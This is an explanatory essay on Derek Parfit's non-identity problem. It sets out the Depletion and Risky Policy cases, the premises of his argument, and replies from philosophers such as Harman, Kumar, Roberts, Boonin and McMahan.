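# Parfit's Depletion and Risky Policy cases: harming future people who owe their existence to us

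## The two cases and why no one is made worse off

The non-identity problem in moral philosophy arises from choices that lead to worse lives in the future and also determine who will live them. If those people would never have existed had we chosen otherwise, and their lives are still worth living, it is hard to see how the choice was bad for them. Yet many such choices seem wrong. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) named the problem. Its best-known statement is chapter 16 of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagines two policies, Depletion and the Risky Policy.

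Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976) describes a smaller-scale case with the same puzzle. A woman who wants to become pregnant learns that she has an illness which would give any child she conceived now a certain handicap. The illness will pass within two months, but she decides not to wait. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, and the child she does have would never have existed. This challenges the natural complaint that she harmed her child, who could have been healthy.

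Parfit also discussed the subject in another paper of that year, *Rights, interests, and possible people* (1976), and other philosophers reached the argument without him. Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, credits Robert Adams, Parfit and Thomas Schwartz with discovering it independently. A review of *Harming Future Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews dates the first mentions to Schwartz in 1978 and Adams in 1979, omitting Parfit's 1976 papers. According to Alan Carter, Schwartz held that the welfare of distant generations cannot justify long-range policies such as conserving energy or controlling pollution. Schwartz's key premise, which Ernest Partridge labels "disappearing beneficiaries", is that any effective attempt to improve life for remote generations causes different people to exist, so the people it was meant to help never exist. Parfit adapted part of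 *Future generations* (1982) for *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), which contains both Depletion and the Risky Policy in forms that he later changed.

### Depletion

In Depletion, a community must choose whether to use up or conserve certain kinds of resources. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, writes that if we deplete, "the quality of life over the next two centuries would be slightly higher" than under Conservation. For many centuries after that, it would be much lower than under Conservation, because people would have to find alternatives to the resources their ancestors had used up. The quotation is from the corrected text; the first printing of the book has three centuries instead of two.

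"Much lower" here means much lower than the quality of life would otherwise have been, not necessarily lower than ours. Parfit distinguishes Lesser Depletion, in which the later people still live much better than we do now, from Greater Depletion, in which they live about as well as we will on average over the next century, and less well than some generations before and after them. Nobody's life is grim in either version. The 1983 paper has only one version, in which life at the lower level would, in Parfit's estimate, "still be well worth living", and it gives less detail about how long the decline lasts.

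Parfit uses "quality of life" to mean something broader than income or happiness. He assumes that one person can be worse off than another, by a little or a lot, but he thinks such comparisons are rough. He grants that nobody could know the effects of two policies in this much detail. But similar effects would sometimes be predictable, and he thinks the case's artificial simplicity "merely clarifies the relevant questions".

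### The Risky Policy

In Parfit's Risky Policy case, a community must choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. The Risky Policy would make the standard of living somewhat higher over the next century. It involves burying nuclear waste, which stays radioactive for thousands of years, in places with no risk of an earthquake for the next few centuries. The community chooses this policy, and many centuries later, after geological changes, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease. The disease kills them at about the age of 40 and has no effects before that. Parfit adds that it strikes only people not yet conceived, and that their lives are worth living although they end early. The catastrophe would not have happened if the community had chosen the other option, the Safe Policy.

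In the 1983 version, the catastrophe comes after two centuries and injures people as well as killing them. Some survivors might be so badly disabled or bereaved that their lives are not worth living. Parfit conceded that the rest of some survivors' lives might not be worth living, but supposed that their lives as a whole would be. A disease that causes no symptoms before death avoids most of this problem.

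Parfit also moved the Risky Policy within his argument. He led with it in 1983, but in the book Depletion comes first, and he describes the Risky Policy as a minor question that readers can skip unless they do not believe that Depletion has a bad effect. The case matters to those readers because it is much harder to deny that thousands of early deaths are bad than to deny that it is bad when people live less well than other people would have lived. Parfit's last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), gives a less exotic version, in which a large community picks a cheaper energy policy that increases global warming. Centuries later, floods, droughts, heat waves and hurricanes kill many people who would not have existed under the more expensive policy.

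### Why a policy changes who exists

Both cases depend on Parfit's Time-Dependence Claim that if your parents had not conceived you when they did, you would never have existed. He quotes a woman who is fascinated by the question of who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and he says she overlooks the answer "No one".

Stated this strictly, the claim is open to dispute. If your mother had conceived a child a few days earlier or later, that child would have grown from the same egg as you, but almost certainly from a different sperm, and would have had only some of your genes. Parfit thinks it may be neither true nor false that this child would have been you. He sets such cases aside and relies on the weaker claim that you would in fact never have existed if your parents had conceived no child within a month of when they conceived you.

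The words "in fact" matter because philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person across different possible histories. On the Origin View, a person could not have grown from any other pair of cells. A child conceived in a different month would grow from a different egg, so the claim follows. On what Parfit calls the Descriptive View, a person's most important distinctive properties fix who that person is. Kant is roughly whoever wrote the *Critique of Pure Reason* and his other works, and he could have had different parents if some other couple's child had written those books. Holders of this view can still agree that no other couple would in fact have produced such a child. To deny this, they would have to believe that someone else would have taken the person's place, for example that a substitute Napoleon would have invaded Russia in 1812 if Napoleon's mother had remained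 childless.

On another view, we can point to Kant lecturing in 1780 and imagine that the same man had a different past, even a different birth. People who hold this view can also accept that this would not have happened. The exception is the view that each person is a soul with no distinguishing features, so that Kant might have been Parfit without anyone noticing. Parfit thinks we should reject that view. His claim assumes less than any of the rival theories, so he can use it without choosing among them.

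Social policies can also affect who is born. A policy that changes the standard of living changes details of people's lives, such as where they work, whom they meet and when they go to bed. As a result, some people marry different partners, and couples who would have married anyway conceive their children at different times. When these children grow up, they marry people who would otherwise have married someone else or no one, so the share of the population that owes its existence to the policy keeps growing. Parfit thinks it plausible that "after one or two centuries" nobody in the community would have existed under both policies. In the first printing he says three centuries. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if no one had invented railways and motor cars.

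### The Nuclear Technician

The 1983 paper also has a contrasting case, in which a technician is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit says we can plausibly assume that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank. They would have escaped harm if he had checked it, so his choice is worse for them in the ordinary way, and the fact that they did not yet exist when he made it seems to be no excuse. In the book Parfit makes the same point with broken glass left in a wood, which wounds a child a hundred years later.

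The assumption is convenient but hard to believe over two centuries. A few pages after the technician, Parfit remarks that the British miners' strike of 1974 affected the timing of thousands of conceptions by making television close down an hour early. One man checking one tank has a far smaller effect at first. He may get home late or hold up a colleague. But if even one couple conceives a different child as a result, that child will affect other people's lives, and two centuries allows several generations of such effects. Parfit later wrote that most people would never have been conceived had their parents' lives gone "even slightly differently" beforehand, and that these effects spread without fading.

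Lawrence Johnson reports that Carter disagreed, holding that what an individual does now can harm or benefit particular future individuals. That is surely right when the gap is short, since a tank that leaks next year will injure people who are already alive. But if the tank leaks two centuries from now, the technician's victims probably owe their existence to his laziness, so he has made none of them worse off.

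Parfit offers a way round this in the 1984 chapter. He allows that very many choices affect who will exist, but says that where we cannot predict the particular effects, we can ignore them morally and treat the choice as if the same people would exist either way. It is not obvious that this helps. In Depletion too, no one can predict which particular people will exist, only that they will be different people, and we can predict the same about the technician's choice. It is safer to stipulate that the technician's choice does not affect who is born. The case then still serves its purpose, which is to present the same sort of catastrophe with victims who would have existed anyway. But if his choice would change who exists, the non-identity problem covers many acts of private carelessness as well as the choices of whole communities.

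### Three kinds of choice

Parfit sorts choices by whether they affect who will ever live and how many people will. Same People Choices affect neither, and the technician's choice is stipulated to be one of these. Same Number Choices affect who lives but not how many, as when the woman in the 1976 paper has one child instead of another. Different Number Choices affect both.

Parfit treats Depletion and the Risky Policy as Same Number Choices, though he points out that two real policies would hardly ever produce exactly the same number of people. This simplification separates the question of whether it matters who exists from the question of whether it is better if more people exist. In 2017 he also distinguished "pure" Same Number Cases, in which nobody exists in both outcomes, from "mixed" ones, in which some people do. Depletion as a whole is mixed, because those of us alive now exist whichever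 policy we choose, and only the distant future, taken by itself, is pure.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning is the same for both policies.

1. The people who live after the decline, or whom the radiation kills, would never have existed if the community had chosen the other policy.
2. Their lives are worth living.
3. Living a life worth living is not worse for someone than never existing.
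4. So the choice is not worse for these people.
5. The choice is not worse for anyone else either.
6. So the choice is worse for no one.
7. Yet there is a moral reason not to make it.

The conclusion at step 6 and the conviction at step 7 are consistent until we add a principle that many people find obvious, that what is bad must be bad for someone. On this narrow person-affecting view, an outcome or choice can be bad only if it is worse for some particular person who does or will exist. If the view is right, step 6 implies that there is nothing bad about what the community did.

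Premise 1 has to be true of every later person who lives badly or dies young. Anyone who would have existed under both policies and is worse off under the one chosen would be a victim in the ordinary sense. The time scales in Depletion matter because, in both printings, the slightly better period lasts long enough for the whole population to be different before the decline begins. *The Nonidentity Problem*, the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the premise more cautiously and says that a conservation choice would "very probably" have changed the conceptions in question. Some critics try to exploit the difference between probable and certain. Parfit also speaks only of "our community", so we must assume either that the bad effects stay within it or that the people outside it would be different too. After many centuries, that seems a modest assumption.

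Premise 2 is part of the description of the cases. It is easiest to accept in Depletion, where even the worse-off later people live about as well as we do. Anyone who thinks their lives are not worth living must think the same of most lives today. In Risky Policy, the premise requires only that about forty years of healthy life can be worth having.

Parfit argues that premise 3 holds whether or not causing someone to exist can benefit that person. If it cannot, a life worth living is still no worse for someone than never having existed. If it can, Depletion benefits the later people, since it gives them lives worth living that they would not otherwise have had, and the Risky Policy benefits even the people it kills. The premise also holds if life and non-existence cannot be compared at all, which is the philosopher David Heyd's view according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If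 the comparison makes no sense, then existing is not worse than not existing.

In an appendix to the book, Parfit defends the idea that existence can be a benefit. The objection is that this idea is confused, because we benefit people only by making them better off than they would have been, and someone who never exists is not badly off. Parfit replies that a dead person is arguably not badly off either, yet we count saving a life as a benefit. If it was good for you that someone saved your life just after it began, you need not deny that it was good for you that it began. He admits that starting a life differs from saving one, because it would not have been worse for you if your life had never begun. Starting to exist can therefore be *good* for you without being *better* for you. He claims only that this position is defensible, and his argument about the two policies does not depend on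 it.

Premise 5 covers everyone else. People alive now and those who live over the next two centuries do slightly better under Depletion. The remaining people are those who would have had the much better lives under Conservation. If the community chooses Depletion, they never exist, so there is nobody for whom this is a loss.

At step 7 Parfit claims only that the great lowering of the quality of life must provide "some moral reason" against Depletion, which other reasons could outweigh. He reports that most people who consider such cases agree, though he names Schwartz among the writers who do not. He is firmer about the Risky Policy and thinks its bad effect is clear. Whether the reason is as strong as it would be if there were victims is a separate question.

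### A worked example

Invented numbers for quality of life make the comparison easier to follow, though they are more exact than any real comparison could be.

| | Conservation | Lesser Depletion | Greater Depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| Later people | 100 | 75 | 51 |

The table's bottom row covers three different populations of later people, one for each policy. Its entries are 25 points lower under Lesser Depletion than under Conservation, and 49 points lower under Greater Depletion, but these differences are not losses to any individual. Present people gain 2 points under either depletion policy. Anna, for example, is alive now and has 52 if the community depletes and 50 if it conserves. Ben lives four centuries from now under Greater Depletion and has 51. He would not exist under Conservation, so his entry in that column is blank rather than zero, and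 he has not lost 49 points. Carla exists only if the community conserves, in which case she has 100. If it depletes, she never exists, so she does not end up with less.

Lesser Depletion works the same way, with someone at 75 in Ben's place, who is much better off than Anna. For the Risky Policy, we can replace Ben's 51 in the table with a life of 40 years, and Carla's 100 with a full life. The two figures belong to different people, so neither person falls from the higher figure to the lower. If Ben were going to exist under both policies, with 100 under Conservation and 51 under Greater Depletion, we could easily object that the community took 49 points from him to give Anna 2.

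## Attempts to show that someone is harmed or wronged

### Harm without a loss

The Risky Policy kills thousands of people, and killing people seems to harm them even if they would not otherwise have been better off. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, agrees that we can be to blame for an injury that leaves someone no worse off. He imagines that a careless driver causes a crash that costs you a leg. A year later war breaks out, and with both legs you would have been conscripted and killed. The driver saved your life, but he is still to blame, because he knew that he might injure someone and could not have known about the war.

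A community that had never heard of the non-identity problem would be in a similar position. It would think it was endangering people who would exist whatever it did, and it would deserve blame for going ahead even though that belief was mistaken. Parfit adds that if we can find no better objection to such policies, it may be best to conceal the problem from those who decide whether to expand nuclear energy.

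The comparison fails for anyone who does understand the problem, since they know in advance that the policy will not be worse for the people it kills. They are more like a surgeon, who knowingly cuts people open. English law once treated surgery as justifiable grievous bodily harm, but we do not object to it when the patient clearly gains more than he loses and has no regrets. If causing someone to exist can benefit that person, the Risky Policy's victims are in a similar position, since they get about forty good years together with the disease that kills them. If it cannot, the policy is merely not worse for them, and so is unlike surgery. Parfit thinks the policy still does not harm them, because in his view an act that is not worse for someone does not harm that person in any morally relevant sense.

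Other philosophers reject that definition. In an example from Seana Shiffrin, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. You end up better off overall, but the blow still harmed you. Elizabeth Harman holds that causing someone to be in a bad condition, such as pain, disease, disability or death, harms them, however they would otherwise have fared. Her account clearly covers the people who die at 40. Eduardo Rivera-López holds that creating someone whose quality of life falls below a normal level counts as harm.

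Harman's account also seems to condemn innocent acts. Every child will feel pain and eventually die, so by her list all parents harm their children. The philosopher Melinda Roberts (2019) points out that a vaccination hurts a child but also protects against measles, and that we judge it by weighing the pain against the protection. In non-identity cases, by stipulation, the good in a person's life at least balances the bad.

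A defender of non-comparative harm can reply that harm is only one reason against an act, and that the good in a child's life normally outweighs it. That answers the worry about ordinary parents, but it also excuses the community, since the lives that end at 40 are worth living too. One difference is that ordinary parents cannot have a child who never suffers, whereas the community could have had descendants who lived full lives. But those descendants would have been other people, so this difference has nothing to do with what the community did to its victims. Non-comparative harm may therefore give the victims a genuine complaint, but it does not explain why that complaint should outweigh the good in their lives.

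It also doesn't help much with Depletion, which need not cause anyone pain or an early death. Even after Greater Depletion, people live about as well as we do, so they fall below a normal threshold only if most of us do too.

### Rights that nobody could fulfil

Perhaps the victims of the Risky Policy have a right to a full life. But nobody could have fulfilled that right, because these particular people could only die at 40 or never exist. Someone who objects to the policy can answer that it is wrong to create people knowing that they will have a right nobody can fulfil.

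Parfit replies that people who are glad to be alive might waive the right. He recalls that when a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man whose mother had been 14 when she had him wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. The man conceded that her age had made his childhood hard for both of them, but he was glad to be alive. If we told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could say that he waived it. In the same way, if I have a right to privacy and ask you to marry me, you do not violate that right by accepting. The victims of the Risky Policy might take the same attitude. If they knew all the facts, they would regret that they were going to die young, but not that they had been born, and so they would not regret the policy.

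Parfit admits that he cannot assume everyone would react like this. He therefore allows that rights may provide part of the objection to the policy, but uses two cases to argue that they cannot provide all of it. Jane has a congenital disease that will kill her painlessly at about 40, and any child she has will have it too. She has no other way to raise a child, and having one would not be worse for anyone else, so she has one. Ruth's situation is the same, except that her disease kills only males and she could pay for in vitro fertilisation that would guarantee a daughter. She saves the money, accepts a one in two chance of having a son, and has a son who will die at about 40. The effects on the two children are the same, but Parfit thinks there is clearly a greater objection to Ruth's choice. Part of that objection must therefore come from the other child she could have had. The Risky Policy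 resembles Ruth's choice, since under the Safe Policy we would have had different descendants and no radiation would have killed them.

Parfit's argument is persuasive but not conclusive. If Jane does not have a child, she gives up her only chance to raise one, while Ruth would give up only some money. Someone who believes in rights could say that the two children have equally strong complaints but that Ruth has a much worse excuse. To test this, suppose Jane does not much want a child and has one only to collect a payment equal to the price of Ruth's treatment. Her choice then looks about as bad as Ruth's, and perhaps worse, since her child is certain to have the disease. If so, rights can explain more of the difference between the original cases than Parfit allows.

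An objector might also say that the Risky Policy kills people, whereas Ruth's son merely inherits his disease. Parfit answers with the Risky Cure for Infertility. In this case, Ann takes a treatment that lets her have a healthy son but carries a one in two risk that she will infect him, twenty years later, with a disease that kills him at about 40. Parfit thinks her choice is no worse than Ruth's, so it should not matter whether we call the result killing.

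James Woodward argues that people can have a complaint when their rights are violated, even if the violation benefits them. In his example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life but was still unfair. This example is stronger than that of the careless driver because Smith's complaint does not seem to depend on what the agent could foresee. Even if the agent had known about the crash and still refused out of racism, Smith would have a grievance. But the agent could have treated Smith fairly, whereas the community has no obvious way to give the same victims a full life.

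David Velleman objects to the idea of waiver itself, arguing that a child who is glad to have been born has not thereby waived his birthright. That seems right, because waiving a right is something a person does, and the man who wrote to *The Times* had not done it when his mother conceived him. But Parfit needs only the weaker claim that we may act on a waiver we expect, as a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient. The surgeon, however, operates for the patient's sake, while the community in Risky Policy buries its waste for its own benefit rather than for the sake of future people.

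However, appeals to rights of this kind can imply that too many acts are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an enslaved couple whose child is certain to be a slave. If it is wrong to create anyone whose right to freedom nobody can fulfil, the couple act wrongly by having a child, which is hard to believe. Hallie Liberto avoids this result by asking whether the people who create the child wrongfully exploit it. The enslaved couple do not, but a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery do. A community that benefits from the Risky Policy while its descendants are killed by it is arguably closer to the second couple.

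### Wronging people by putting them at risk

Kumar (2018) argues in *Risking Future Generations* that the Risky Policy wrongs later people whether or not the earthquake comes. He compares the policy to speeding past a parent who is teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The driver hits nobody, but has wronged them both by exposing them to the risk.

Kumar's argument uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which we wrong people by ignoring principles for the general regulation of conduct that no one could reasonably reject. Whether someone could reasonably reject a principle depends on the reasons that people in a certain kind of position typically have, such as reasons to want security against bodily injury. Kumar calls these positions standpoints, and we do not need to know who will occupy them. He thinks people also face risks as members of a type. A man who wants to know his risk of going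 bald by 50 looks at how often this happens to men of his age, class and ethnicity. So we can put the people of the further future at risk without knowing who they will be. Anyone in their position has strong reason to reject a principle that lets us shorten lives for small gains to ourselves, and if we act on it, we wrong whoever turns out to be in that position.

This also gives Kumar an answer about waiver and regret. The victims cannot wholly regret the policy, because they do not regret existing. But their regret reflects their own view in hindsight, whereas whether we acted permissibly depends on the reasons we had to consider when we chose. They can therefore blame us for the decision even if they do not wholly regret it.

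The weak point in Kumar's argument is his assumption that an interest in existing plays no part in the standpoint. We know when we choose that everyone the radiation kills will owe their existence to the policy, and this fact is as general and predictable as the risk. If we describe the victims as people whose only alternative to dying at 40 was never existing, it is much less clear that they have reason to reject the principle. Kumar could reply that nobody needs to be brought into existence, so we cannot offer existence as compensation for an early death. That may be right, but it is a substantial claim about the value of existence, and the rest of his argument depends on it.

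Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a form of contractualism without standpoints in a 2016 paper and in her book *What We Owe to Future People* (2024). On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, we owe justification to people who will in fact exist, just as we do to people alive now, but not to merely possible people. The entry objects that this gives actual people a special status. That status is a problem in the Risky Policy case because our choice determines who is actual. If we choose the Safe Policy, the people who would have died at 40 are merely possible, and we owe them no justification.

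### Why rights do little against Lesser Depletion

After Lesser Depletion, later people live much better than we do, and they can hardly have a right to live better still. They also have no right to a share of the particular resources we used up. Parfit points out that using up a resource would not be objectionable if we also invented technology that gave our successors the same range of opportunities.

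To show that non-identity does not cause this, Parfit supposes that the same people would exist whichever policy we chose. Lesser Depletion would then deny them large benefits for the sake of small ones for ourselves. The reason against doing this is one of beneficence, the part of morality concerned with benefiting people and protecting them from harm. It would not be an injustice, since they would be better off than us. To call it a violation of rights, one would have to think, like William Godwin, that everyone has a right to whatever utilitarianism implies they should get. If rights do not explain the objection in this case, we should not expect them to explain it when our choice of policy affects who exists.

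They do a little better against Greater Depletion, because the people who live after it have fewer opportunities than some generations before and after them, and might claim a right to equal opportunities. Kumar's argument has a similar limit, since it concerns lives that are "significantly compromised", and a life much better than ours is not compromised in that way.

### Roberts and Greene on probability

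Woodward calls the situation in which the radiation victims are better off an "unobtainable baseline". Roberts (2007), in *The Non-identity Fallacy*, disagrees, arguing that the same people could have existed under the better policy. This was extremely unlikely, but before anyone chose, it was also extremely unlikely that they would exist under the worse one. She thinks the usual argument for Depletion's harmlessness misuses these probabilities by taking a later person's existence under Depletion for granted, because that person does in fact exist, while treating their existence under Conservation as a remote chance.

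Take Dora, who lives after Lesser Depletion and has 75 on the invented scale in the table above. Let *p* be the chance that she would ever exist, judged on the information available before the choice. Nobody had any reason to think *p* was higher under one policy than the other. If she had existed under Conservation, she would have had 100. Counting only what she gets if she exists, her expected well-being is:

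- under Lesser Depletion, 75*p*
- under Conservation, 100*p*

Depletion therefore lowers the expected value for her by 25*p*. Her never existing was equally likely under both policies, so whatever value we give it cancels out. The same reasoning applies to the Risky Policy, with 40 years and a full life in place of 75 and 100. It does not apply to Jane's child, who could not have existed without the disease, and Roberts thinks such choices are less clearly wrong.

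Greene, in *Roberts on Depletion*, accepts that the probabilities are equal but argues that this harm is many orders of magnitude too small to explain what is wrong with Depletion. Dora's existence depends on one particular sperm reaching one particular egg, and on a similar accident in every generation between the choice and her birth. Even on the very generous assumption that *p* is one in a trillion, her expected loss is 25 trillionths of a point. Anna, who is alive now, gains 2 points from Depletion, 80 billion times as much.

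An obvious response is to add up the losses. Suppose there are *N* possible later people, each with the same chance *p* of existing under either policy. The expected number who will exist is *Np*, and the total expected loss is 25*Np*. If *Np* is a billion, the loss is 25 billion points, which is the difference between a billion people at 75 and a billion people at 100. Adding up the losses therefore restores all the weight that Greene found missing.

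But nearly all of this loss belongs to people who never exist, and Roberts holds that people cannot be harmed in a world where they never exist. The expected losses of the billion people who do exist after Depletion add up to 0.025 points, far less than Anna alone gains.

If we count everyone who might have existed, it is hard to see what makes the view person-affecting. Suppose Depletion also doubled the later population, so that each possible person's chance of existing rose from *p* to 2*p*. If never existing counts as zero, each would have an expected 150*p* under Depletion and 100*p* under Conservation. Depletion would then be better for every possible person just because it created more people, which is the kind of reasoning person-affecting views are supposed to avoid.

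Roberts can also resist Greene with the account in her book *The Existence Puzzles* (2024), which she sets out in her Stanford Encyclopedia entry. On this account, someone is worse off if she does better in some other future that was practically accessible, and whether the choice was wrong also depends on probability. Roberts can then say that Dora has lost the full 25 points, since in some accessible future she exists and has 100. However, a future can be accessible in this sense even if nobody could have identified how to reach it, so almost anyone could have been better off, including the people who would live under Conservation. Roberts also offers the test only as a necessary condition for a choice to be wrong. Depletion may meet that condition without our knowing why Dora's loss should outweigh Anna's gain.

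### The same people under another description

Both sides of this exchange assume that Dora could only have grown from the egg and sperm she actually came from. Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, rejects this assumption because he thinks our criteria for identity across possible histories are too vague to support such fine distinctions. He argues that on a coarser conception, the same child could have been born impaired or healthy. If he is right, our choices can harm future people in the ordinary sense of making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and there is no non-identity problem. The idea is most tempting for two possible children of the same couple. Four centuries after Depletion, the couples would be different too, and nothing would single out any one person living under Conservation as Dora.

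Caspar Hare grants that different people would exist under each policy, but he appeals to descriptions that fit both groups. "The people of the 25th century" are worse off under Depletion than under Conservation if the phrase refers to whoever is alive then under each policy. Philosophers call this harm *de dicto*, meaning that it attaches to the description and not to any individual. This kind of harm occurs in the Risky Policy and both versions of Depletion, however well off the later people are.

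Parfit had already considered a claim of this kind. We might tell a 14-year-old girl that it will be worse for her child if she has him now. This is true if "her child" can mean any child she might have, but it is not true of the child she actually has. Parfit concludes that the claim "appeals to a new principle", which we would have to explain and justify. He compares this to a general who makes sure he is always on the winning side. The general might do this by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose, but only winning battles takes military skill. Similarly, we could make the people of the 25th century better off by improving their lives or by causing other people to live instead, but the familiar principle against harming people applies only to improving their lives. Hare could accept that his principle is new and still think it true, but he would then have to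 explain why it matters that some people live less well than others would have lived in their place.

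## How much it matters that no one is worse off

Someone who finds no victim in Depletion may still think it a bad choice. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks how much the absence of a victim matters. It might remove the objection to Depletion entirely, make it weaker than it would be if the same people were going to exist either way, or make no difference. In his 2017 paper, Parfit points out that the problem is important whichever answer is right. If non-identity weakens the objection, we have less reason to worry about what our policies do to the distant future. If it does not, many moral theories are mistaken, because they assume that it must.

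### All the difference

Heyd thinks we cannot compare existing with never existing, so he concludes that creating someone cannot harm that person and therefore cannot be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts this even for a child whose life would not be worth living. He puts such choices in a separate category, the "genethical", where they are neither wrong nor permissible. He also notes that a choice which creates badly off people often harms others too. For example, someone who buries broken glass before conceiving a child may injure a neighbour's child, who would have existed anyway. This point does not apply to Depletion, because no one alive after several centuries would have existed if we had chosen differently.

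The philosopher David Boonin limits his claim to lives worth living. In his main example, Wilma could avoid having a blind child by taking a daily pill for two months before she conceives. She doesn't bother, and has a blind daughter, Pebbles, instead of a sighted son, Rocks. Her choice does not make Pebbles worse off. If harming people means making them worse off, and nobody else is affected, Wilma harms no one. If an act that harms no one wrongs no one, and an act that wrongs no one is not wrong, Wilma does nothing wrong.

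In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) defends accepting this conclusion because he thinks every attempt to reject a premise fails. An objection has to defeat any weaker version of the premise that would still yield the conclusion. Molly Gardner, for example, counts Pebbles's blindness as a harm because she would be better off if she existed without it. Boonin replies that we could then revise the premise linking harm to wronging and reach the same result. If Wilma had blinded Pebbles after she was born, Pebbles would have good reason to resent it and wish Wilma had not done it. It is much harder to see why she should wish that Wilma had not conceived her. Some philosophers would still reject the last premise. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* points out that it conflicts with act-consequentialism, which holds that an act can be wrong just because another would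 have had better results.

Boonin agrees that Wilma makes things go worse. He compares her choice to not giving a charity a fairly small sum that would save a distant child's life. Most people think this is not wrong, although giving would be better. The comparison fits Wilma's case better than it fits the Risky Policy, because there the community itself buries the waste that kills people. Boonin accepts that even such a policy is not wrong. He calls this the "Even More Implausible Conclusion", but accepts it because he thinks the other solutions are worse.

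Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse if we could instead have done something that was worse for no one, violated no one's rights and had no other moral flaw. By this principle, Wilma acts wrongly if we assume that taking the pills would not have been worse for her. A single wrong act without a victim is enough to refute Boonin's general claim. But the reply does not settle Depletion, because Conservation is worse for people alive now, who get 50 instead of 52 in the worked example. To condemn the community, we also have to say how much present people must give up for a better future, and Boonin's charity example is a reminder that many people would not require much.

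Boonin also tries to explain why we think such choices are wrong. On his account, choices that lead to people being badly off have usually made those people worse off. We find it hard to keep in mind that non-identity cases are different, so we see wrongdoing where there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that people who understand the difference still think Depletion is wrong. That is some evidence against Boonin, though a habit of thought can persist after we know it misleads us, as a visual illusion does. A bigger difficulty is that we can also object to Depletion by saying that other people could have lived much better. This objection doesn't mention victims, so confusion about who is worse off does not explain its appeal.

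The early deaths in the Risky Policy make it a harder case than Depletion for people like Heyd and Boonin, as Parfit intended. Part of the reason may be that the earthquake, unlike the policy, is worse for the people it kills, who would otherwise have lived decades longer. A defender of the narrow person-affecting view can admit this and still say that the policy is not bad for these people, since it caused them to exist as well as to get the disease. Boonin can even admit that the policy makes things go much worse. The case is therefore strong evidence that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, but weaker evidence that bringing about such an outcome can be wrong.

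### Some difference

Jeff McMahan, who edited Parfit's 2017 paper for publication, thinks we have reasons of both kinds. McMahan and Savulescu (2023) call this the Two-Tier View in *Reasons and Reproduction*. On this view, we have a reason to cause a better-off person to exist instead of someone less well off, but it is weaker than our reason to give one person an equal benefit. Allen Buchanan and colleagues also combine two principles, M and N. M protects a particular child from serious harm. Under N, parents should not have a child who will face serious suffering or limited opportunity if they could have a different child who would not.

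McMahan and Savulescu support their view with a choice between two ways of adding 20 years of life. We can save a 60-year-old, who will then live to 80, or we can cause someone who will live to 80 to exist instead of someone else who would die at 60. Most people think the reason to save the 60-year-old is stronger. But this may be because the 60-year-old is already alive and the other two people are not. Caring more about people who already exist would not make the objection to Depletion weaker than the objection to a version in which the same future people exist either way.

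On the Two-Tier View, Depletion is still wrong under almost any weighting. Suppose that there is one later person for every present person, that we can add up gains and losses, and that a difference between two people's lives counts for only a fraction *w* of the same difference within one life. Lesser Depletion gives each present person 2 points and leaves each later person with 75, where someone else would have had 100. The objection outweighs the gain if 25*w* is more than 2, which means *w* must be more than 0.08. For Greater Depletion, where the gap is 49 points, *w* need only be a little over 0.04. The threshold is lower if later people outnumber those who gain, as they probably would, since the decline lasts for many centuries and the gains for two.

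In closer cases the answer would depend on the value of *w*, which is hard to determine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody has specified views of this kind in enough detail to test them. McMahan and Savulescu think the law should let parents select a deaf embryo but forbid them to deafen an infant. This might suggest that *w* is small, though the example does not isolate the effect of non-identity, because the infant already exists and arguably has a right not to be deafened. In *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, McMahan (2021) discusses a case much like Depletion, in which our emissions cause catastrophic climate change a century from now. He thinks the core objection is that we would cause less well-off people to exist instead of better-off people. He argues that this objection is somewhat weaker than people tend to suppose, which still leaves a wide range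 of possible weights.

Parfit's objection to the Two-Tier View applies whatever the weight is. He imagines three possible outcomes, in each of which two of three people exist and live to the ages shown:

| | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

Tom lives 20 years longer in B than in A. Dick also lives 20 years longer in A than Harry does in B, but on this view that difference counts for less because it is between two different people, so B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because Harry lives longer in C, and A is better than C because Dick lives longer in A. The view therefore ranks the three outcomes in a circle, but Parfit thinks they are plainly equally good.

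The philosopher Larry Temkin suggests that the ranking might depend on which outcomes are available. Parfit rejects this as a claim about how good outcomes are, but allows that it could be true of what we ought to do. His objection therefore doesn't rule out the view of McMahan and Savulescu, who state it in terms of reasons for acting. Parfit finds it plausible that we should sometimes give smaller benefits to people alive now instead of larger ones to future people. But he warns that if every generation did this, we and our successors "might together wreck the Earth". A series of generations that each chose Depletion would be an example.

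### No difference

Parfit's main argument for the No-Difference View uses a case called the Medical Programmes. A pregnant woman with Condition J will have a child with a certain disability unless she gets a simple treatment. A woman who has Condition K when she conceives will have a child with the same disability. Condition K has no treatment, but it always goes away within two months. Pregnancy Testing would find and treat women with Condition J, while Preconception Testing would find women with Condition K and advise them to wait two months before conceiving. There is only enough money for one programme. Either would mean that 1,000 couples a year had a child without the disability instead of a child with it.

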